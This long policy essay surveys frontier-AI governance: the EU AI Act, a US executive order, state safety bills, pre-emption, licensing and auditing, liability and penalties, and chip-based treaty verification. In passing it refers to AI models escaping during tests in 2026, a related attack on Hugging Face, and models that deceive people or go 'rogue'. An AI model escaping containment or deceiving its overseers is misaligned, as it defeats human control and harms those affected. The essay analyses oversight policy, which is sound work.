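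The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so judging the Act by that attack would be unfair. No American law gives a regulator comparable power over a frontier model.

Even so, "sufficient" is too strong. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the summer's escapes happened in tests. Virkkunen can reply that a developer who later sells the model in Europe must account for how it managed the risks throughout. But if a company used a dangerous model only inside its Californian laboratories for a year, the Commission would have little power over it until release. The safety code is also voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can propose its own way of doing so. Virkkunen herself says that the models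 are becoming harder to evaluate and that competition tempts companies to sell products without enough testing.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The United States has no federal law specifically governing frontier models, according to NDTV. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, instead invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

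Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text forbids such an approval system. Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, objected that companies could still release powerful models under the order (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

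The Treasury and two security agencies decide which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Keeping the test secret makes some sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But a month after officials completed the general framework for the reviews, they still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't tell which models the government has examined, or whether it found anything alarming.

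The government can still stop a model when it wants to. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, writing in Persuasion in June, says the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. Miotti cites this as evidence that such tools fall short of a ban on superintelligence. The case also weakens the argument that avoiding licences leaves companies free, because Anthropic had to disable the models even though there was no permit to apply for. A licensing law could at least have given it published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

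### What state campaigners won and lost

Campaigners came close to winning much stronger American rules in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety were among the bill's sponsors. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

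Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

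New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the ban was removed in later negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement like the one in SB 1047. Of that bill's demands, campaigners have won public safety plans in several states and audits in one, but no shutdown requirement or release ban in California, New York or Illinois.

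Campaigners lost outright in Utah, where the opposition came from Washington. Republican Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have preferred him for many reasons, but the White House's hostility evidently didn't end his political career.

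### The fight over federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means national law overrides state law. AI companies have sought it because the laws they most want to escape are state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

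The industry argues for consistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, fears that small firms will leave states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

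Those numbers are a poor argument against frontier safety laws in particular, since California, New York and Illinois apply theirs to only a few very large developers. Nick Moës of The Future Society expects these companies to follow the strictest standard everywhere, because training a separate model for each jurisdiction would be far too expensive. Following the strictest standard works when one state asks for more than another, but not when their laws conflict. Schruers gives an example from online safety, where some rules require websites to verify users' ages and others restrict the data they would need to do so.

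In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

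In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved their frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In return, it would bar states from creating new duties for AI developers in those areas. Under the bill, other states could not copy Illinois's audit requirement.

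After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, Trahan rewrote the pre-emption clause so that more protective state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

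Campaigners would gain a lot from a federal minimum, but courts may struggle to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If Congress required an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within three days but no audit, each law would be stricter in one respect. Comparing the laws duty by duty would solve most of this problem, but companies would still face some of the differing state rules they wanted to avoid. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

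### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Licensing could help the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers, test laboratories and a long wait for approval, while a new one may run out of money first. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months to get, so the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. It also cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, which is some evidence for the concern that licensing would favor large developers.

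The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous assessment by a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Other large developers would have an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

Exemptions don't help a company that has just grown past the threshold and must wait for an assessment. If three approved organisations could each assess six models a year, and ten developers each wanted to release four, the developers would need 40 assessments but could get only 18. Established companies might already have contracts with the assessors, leaving a newcomer at the back of the queue. Legislators could require assessors to take applicants in the order they apply, or could let a release go ahead if the assessment isn't finished by a deadline.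 But a deadline would give developers a reason to keep assessors too busy to meet it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office would study the capacity of this market every year, which is sensible but wouldn't itself increase the number of assessors.

The objection is much stronger against licensing every AI product than against supervising a few frontier developers. An assessment would add little to those developers' training costs and, if delays stay short, probably wouldn't determine which companies can compete at the frontier.

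### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Accountants have long had this problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud became public. Fiefia says Utah's lawmakers want to avoid such conflicts if they make AI audits compulsory, but without expanding the government.

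Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted private verification for years, believes that licensing solves much of the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate (Fathom, 2026), and verifiers would compete to improve their methods. The bill also contains rules on conflicts of interest.

Revoking a verifier's license only after a disaster is a weak deterrent. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could collect fees for ten years before anyone noticed, and competition might favor the least strict one. The government would do better to retest a sample of approved models itself, so that it could act on serious flaws the verifier had missed before anyone was harmed. Fathom concedes a related point when it asks for powers to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

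Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest but create a political one, because a government can also obstruct tests for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration, for example, prevented American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026. As a compromise, every large developer could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors so that companies could not choose lenient ones.

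Under any of these arrangements, Schruers points out, lawmakers would still need to define what an AI audit should measure. He suggests that established standards bodies do it. Without a definition, even an independent auditor could approve a weak plan because the company follows it, as under the White House accord. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this for the largest companies by having verifiers judge whether the plan itself keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when staff use the model internally. Nobody has much experience of making that judgement, but the incident registry that the scientists want would give auditors some evidence to base it on.

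## Due diligence, liability and penalties

A company is more likely to fix a weak safeguard found by an auditor if ignoring the finding costs money. Proposals for frontier AI would raise that cost by requiring companies to look for harm in advance, making them compensate victims afterwards, or punishing them. Builders already face all three measures. They must inspect scaffolding and compensate a passer-by hurt by a falling plank, and they may go to prison if they send workers up knowing that a support is broken.

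### Looking for harm in advance

The rights groups want to make *human-rights due diligence* compulsory. It should continue throughout an AI system's life, according to the UN report described in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed guiding principles under which every business should carry it out, although no court enforces them directly. A company should assess the harm it might cause, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report publicly. If it can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them.

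A frontier developer would have to start with the people who prepare its data. Contractors, often in poorer countries, label text and images so that a model learns to avoid violent or sexual material. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who did this for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm took home less than $2 an hour. The developer would need to know who does the work at every level of subcontracting, what they earn and whether they get psychological help. If the pay was too low, the developer should normally pay the supplier more. Dropping the supplier would protect the developer's reputation, but the workers would lose their jobs.

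Before choosing a site for a data centre, the developer would ask the neighbours about noise, water and electricity, and measure the pollution from any gas turbines. It would have to do this before signing contracts, while objections could still change the plan. It would then examine the finished model for harm to users and to people who never use it, such as job applicants whom an employer's software might reject unfairly. It would also look at its customers, including armies and police forces.

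The due diligence process ranks harms by severity, so even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe belongs near the top, which should address a concern of campaigners who worry about extinction. But it doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so a developer could complete every step conscientiously and still train a model that ControlAI would want to ban.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to making due diligence compulsory for frontier developers. In early 2026 the EU limited the directive to very large companies, postponed their duties until July 2029 and removed a clause that would have given victims an EU-wide right to sue. The directive covers suppliers, so it could help data workers, but it doesn't cover what customers do with a product, such as fraud and surveillance.

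### From voluntary due diligence to criminal liability

In 2023 Amnesty International's *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* asked developers of generative AI to adopt due diligence themselves. Rights groups now ask for more, and the joint statement published by Media Rights Agenda would back the duty with civil and criminal liability. It doesn't specify which failures should be crimes, how long the sentences should be, or whether an executive must have known about the danger to be guilty. Legislators would have to decide whether a poor risk assessment could lead to prison, or whether only someone who concealed an adequate assessment could be imprisoned.

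*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for developers, and the businesses that use their models, to be liable for defects, misleading claims about what a model can do, and inadequate safety controls. Nobody could escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Time limits for lawsuits would allow for harm that takes years to appear. The Declaration reserves criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

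In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the Declaration, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. That is good evidence of support for compensation, but it is little help in estimating how many would send executives to prison.

The MAP-AI open letter takes a milder approach. A research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) organised it, and 80 organisations and experts had endorsed it by early October 2026. According to APC's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, the letter asks leading AI companies to adopt, or apply more thoroughly, the UN principles, similar OECD guidelines and GNI's own principles. It asks governments to base their rules on human-rights law, keep them narrow and enforce them with due process. It also favours several overlapping initiatives over one comprehensive treaty and a single global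 regulator.

GNI's members include leading technology companies, which may explain some of the mildness. But rights groups also have reason to want narrow laws, because governments have often used broad ones against journalists and protesters. The letter's endorsers want the new warnings from AI companies to reinforce older complaints about biased outputs and the exploitation of data workers, not displace them.

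The position of Volker Türk, the UN rights chief, falls between those of the two groups. His letter of 14 September 2026 called for compulsory, continuous due diligence and asked the states that host frontier developers to hold those developers accountable. He described regulation shared with the industry as an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient", according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. He left the penalties to governments, but insisted that AI systems should have no legal personality and that identifiable humans must remain responsible for what AI agents do. Otherwise, a company might try to shift blame to an agent that has no money and can't be imprisoned.

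Governments have accepted some of this in principle. In 2025 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that cooperate on internet freedom, supported due diligence and access to remedies, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement urging human rights–centred global AI governance*. According to ReliefWeb, the UN's expert group on business and human rights sees a shift from voluntary guidelines to binding law but still finds the rules fragmented and full of broad exceptions.

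### Making finance more expensive

The rights groups' call for investors to stop financing frontier AI could raise developers' borrowing costs even if only some investors agreed, and no regulator would have to prove that a developer had broken a rule. A developer borrowing $30 billion would pay $300 million more each year if the remaining lenders charged one extra percentage point of interest.

A general refusal, however, would treat careful and careless developers alike. That makes sense if the aim is to stop them all, as the signatories want, but it gives no developer a reason to be safer than its rivals. Lenders who wanted to encourage caution could instead charge a higher rate to any company that fails an independent safety audit. The groups also want investors to disclose their exposure, which is easier and would at least show people with pensions how much of their savings depends on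 the AI race.

### Compensation after the harm

People harmed by AI, such as fraud victims and rejected job applicants, need a court that will hear their claims. IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that current rules rarely guarantee them an effective remedy. UN News (2025) reported that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had found that companies could be accountable for abuses linked to their operations, suppliers or environmental practices. Those rulings might help a data worker or someone living near a data centre more than someone harmed by a model's output.

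The EU has made it easier for some victims to claim compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes full proof excessively difficult. The directive sets no ceiling on compensation. Claims normally expire ten years after the product was sold, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which partly meets the Declaration's demand on time limits.

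But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also wouldn't help a father who sent his savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Most of the harms the rights groups list, including surveillance and lost entry-level jobs, wouldn't be covered either.

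The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped some victims of AI harm. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but a court could often have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Victims who can't use the product liability rules therefore depend mainly on national laws, which vary a good deal.

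### When the harm is larger than the company

Having to compensate victims gives a company a good reason to be careful, as long as it can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and runs a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the company. A high share price wouldn't ensure that the company could pay, because the shares would collapse after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money.

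Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a joint fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund can provide about $16 billion. Governments could require the same of AI developers, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers' safeguards. But a similar amount would cover less than 2% of the trillion dollars in the example, and insurers would have very little experience to base premiums on.

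The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for near misses. If an AI agent did modest damage, a court could add $100 million to the award if it found that the same carelessness had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars' worth. The company would then pay for the risk while it was still solvent. But experts disagree enormously about such probabilities, and American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the ordinary compensation. Weil's idea is a useful way to punish a bad near miss, but for the worst risks governments would still need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

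### The largest penalty under each instrument

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The table shows the most it could have to pay for breaking each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Largest penalty | In dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue | $600 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide revenue | $1.4 billion | 7% |
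| EU due diligence directive (from July 2029) | 3% of worldwide revenue | $600 million | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | 0.015% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (bill) | At least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum | $365 million at the minimum rate for a year | 1.8% |
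| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Dissolution of the company | Everything it owns | Not comparable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation, with no ceiling | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

The joint statement, the Declaration and the MAP-AI letter specify no amounts.

California's largest fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue, and even 100 such fines would equal only 0.5% of its annual revenue. These fines are very small compared with the danger described in September 2026 by the sponsors of three state frontier AI laws, who warned that much of the digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers couldn't keep models from going rogue (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). However, a company may fear bad publicity more than the fine.

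Before negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, New York's legislature had passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 was better designed because it tied its largest fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million, and the maximum would have grown as models became more expensive to train.

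The European fines are large enough to affect a company's plans, but how well they deter violations depends on the chance of getting caught. If regulators discovered only one violation in ten, a $600 million fine would have an expected cost of $60 million, about a day's revenue. A company might accept that to release a model several weeks early. It would probably worry more about the Commission's power to take the model off the European market. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, losing that market for a year would cost $5 billion.

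### Prison and dissolution in the American bill

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, people who recklessly violate certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. They could include company decision-makers and people unconnected to any company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

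The harshest penalty is what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". A court case would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. No company could treat that as an ordinary business expense. But prosecutors may hesitate to seek this penalty because it also hurts employees and customers who did nothing wrong. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, practically closed after its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. If an AI company were dissolved without a plan to secure or destroy its models' weights, a bankruptcy sale could also hand them to a less careful owner.

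Criminal laws have to be clear enough for people to know when they are breaking them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's recklessness requirement would protect an engineer who reasonably failed to foresee a danger. It would help much less if everybody already knew that current models could deceive people, because working on one might then look like knowingly taking the risk. A short list of prohibited acts, such as training without a permit, would be a much better basis for prison terms than a broad list of capabilities.

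### Would the threat of prison discourage disclosure?

Proposals to make AI developers criminally liable predate the incidents of 2026. A model bill published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, included criminal liability, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*. The main practical objection is that people who fear prosecution will keep quiet about problems. An incident report can become evidence against whoever wrote it, so managers might stop looking for problems or have lawyers rewrite every report until it contained very little information. Regulators would then know less about dangerous models than before.

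Suppose, to use invented figures, that a manager who reports a model's escape has a 5% chance of being prosecuted. If outsiders discover only one in five hidden escapes, and the chance of prosecution after discovery is the same, hiding the escape reduces the risk to 1%. But if concealment is itself a crime, and prosecutors charge it whenever they discover it, hiding the escape carries a 20% risk, four times the risk of reporting it.

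American law already punishes concealment in a related field. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for trying to hide a data breach from federal regulators, not for failing to prevent it. American aviation rules also encourage disclosure. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation authority, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

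AI legislation could combine the two by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes and reserving prison for those who hide incidents or knowingly ignore serious warnings. Such a law would have given an OpenAI manager who reported the Hugging Face attack as soon as the company discovered it some protection over the badly isolated test. It would not have protected managers who let the experiments continue after employees had warned them, if that account is accurate.

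## Checking that states and companies comply

A penalty for hiding an incident deters nobody if outsiders can never discover the incident. Within one country, police can search a laboratory and seize its records, but countries that agree to limit AI need verification, a way for each to check that the others are keeping the agreement. The usual starting point is the chips that developers use to train their models.

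### Why inspectors would count chips

A frontier developer needs skilled staff, data, algorithms and computing power. Large collections of AI chips are easier to track than algorithms because they fill buildings, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Electricity use can also be measured, but almost everything people do uses electricity, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect tracking chips to intrude less on the rest of the economy than tracking electricity.

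Inspectors at a small number of factories could count nearly every new AI chip, because only a few companies make the chips and their key components. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. However, China is building its own supply chain.

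The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone buys that many casually. Each draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Power lines that carry that much are visible from space. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI notes in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

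Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, none of which would appear in a register that covers only new chips.

### The parties to MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has fifteen articles, and nearly all of them have a precedent in arms control. Any country could join, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that manages inspections. Each would also verify compliance itself, using everything the technical body learned, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

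Other countries would have much less influence. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions, and an amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed. India could therefore be bound by a rule it had opposed. In return, countries that joined could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while the draft's default is that countries outside the treaty may not buy any. This is a strong incentive to join, although a government might reasonably call it pressure.

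Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China regards it as Chinese territory and would not accept it as a separate state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan might still hesitate to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories.

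### From the register to the inspection

Each country would first have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of small clusters could keep using their chips remotely after moving them. A register would list the chips' locations and serial numbers and be updated at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that companies could not declare chips scrap and then secretly repair them.

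Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft would ban the largest training runs and require developers to get permission for medium-sized ones. Developers would submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computation the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. A French hospital training a medium-sized model to read scans might need both approvals, unless the technical body had exempted medical technology.

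Inspectors would also need to know whether a data centre that claims to run a chatbot is secretly training a new model. Chips exchange much more data during training than when they answer customers, so slow cables between machines would largely prevent training while still allowing the chatbot to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists such cable limits among the methods it describes as underexplored or particularly promising. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of the declared work to check that the results roughly match.

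Power meters offer another check. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can run for at most 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors estimate 7 million from the meter readings, but the company's declared jobs account for only 5 million, they would ask about the other 2 million, which is enough for seven training runs at the draft's upper limit. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

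A *challenge inspection* is a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and could receive up to 20 such visits a year. While the inspectors waited, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote.

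MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues would add regular meetings between employees and inspectors, because a government can block anonymous letters more easily than a conversation it has agreed to allow. MIRI's draft also provides for interviews with researchers, but it lets their home government supervise them, and few researchers would report a secret military project in front of an official from their own government.

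Finally, countries would use satellites, intercepted communications and spies, as they do now. They would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide banned activity from them. International inspectors need this intelligence. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Policing research

The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make those chips. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The rest would be illegal, as would funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

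To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments have kept track of dangerous expertise before. From 1994, an international centre found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists to give them less reason to sell their skills abroad.

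This part of the draft is the most intrusive and probably the weakest. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a method for translating between languages, and a regulator in 2017 might well have classified it as a harmless application. In the United States, a ban on publication would also face a constitutional challenge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine, in 1979.

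### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and identified six fairly independent ways to verify rules on AI. They call these "layers" because a cheat who gets past one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could reveal | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code and data a chip used | Some exist, but none is secure enough yet | The owner or manufacturer may have tampered with the chip |
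| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the company's declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encryption can hide the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips doing more work than declared | Needs better analysis and perhaps millions of sensors | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about | Usable soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
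| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and nervous answers | Usable soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and messages | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The methods of checking compliance that depend on people are ready first, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. More than 280 people contributed to GPT-4 and more than 1,200 to Google's early Gemini models, so a project of that size would be difficult to keep secret. But AI is taking over more of the engineering, and a future project may need far fewer people.

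The technical methods need years of work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls inside chips that could resist a capable government afraid of getting caught. They saw little progress in the following year and thought the work would still take two to five years. Adding the controls to existing chips might take another year or two. If that proved impossible, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

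Security features also have a poor record. In 2020 a team that included a graduate student broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended exercises in which experts take the role of the cheater. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such tests as unfinished work.

Even good sensors might not be accurate enough for MIRI's limits. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. For 10,000 chips, a 5% measurement error is 360,000 chip-hours a month, which is more than the roughly 280,000 needed for a run that breaks the draft's upper limit. A company could hide one such run every month without looking suspicious. The same sensors would easily detect a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take those 10,000 chips more than a year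 and a half.

### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

Suppose a defence ministry hides 1,000 H100 chips in a warehouse on an army base. They would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. With cooling and other equipment, they might use 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a small factory. A satellite might pick up some extra heat, but an army base has many warm buildings, so the warehouse might not stand out.

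The most likely sign of a violation is a mismatch between records. A distributor's records might show that a state university bought 1,000 chips two years ago, while the national register lists only 200 there. The university could not explain the gap by saying it had thrown the other 800 away, because inspectors would have had to witness their destruction. Inspectors could then interview the university's technicians and the firm that installed the cooling.

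If the ministry bought smuggled chips, there might be no record to compare, and discovery would depend on an informer or on agents in the smuggling network. To use invented figures, if each person who knows the secret has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is 18% with ten people, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. The ministry would therefore keep the project as small as possible.

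The table uses the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume. The second column gives the time to reach the draft's upper limit, and the third gives the time to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Most useful signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Satellite images, power lines, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | The same, plus smuggling |
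| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Sales records, smuggling, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Sales records, smuggling, whistleblowers |

Scher and colleagues want authorities to find clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, and the smallest within two years. A well-prepared ministry with 1,000 chips could almost finish an illegal training run before the deadline for finding it. But training its model would take less computation than training DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download, so with today's methods a cluster this small would breach the treaty without posing much danger to the world.

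### What nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

Nuclear inspection is the most encouraging precedent. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, many of them civilian power stations, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals that show tampering. Rivals have also accepted inspectors at sensitive sites. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories and X-ray some of the vehicles that left.

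Chip factories, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, rare and hard to copy. The comparison is much weaker for detecting past violations and setting limits. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that an inspector can collect with a cloth years later, but a chip that has trained an illegal model looks like any other once its owner has wiped the memory. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes very little, and the IAEA has used the same benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for decades, whereas AI developers need much less computation each year to get the same result.

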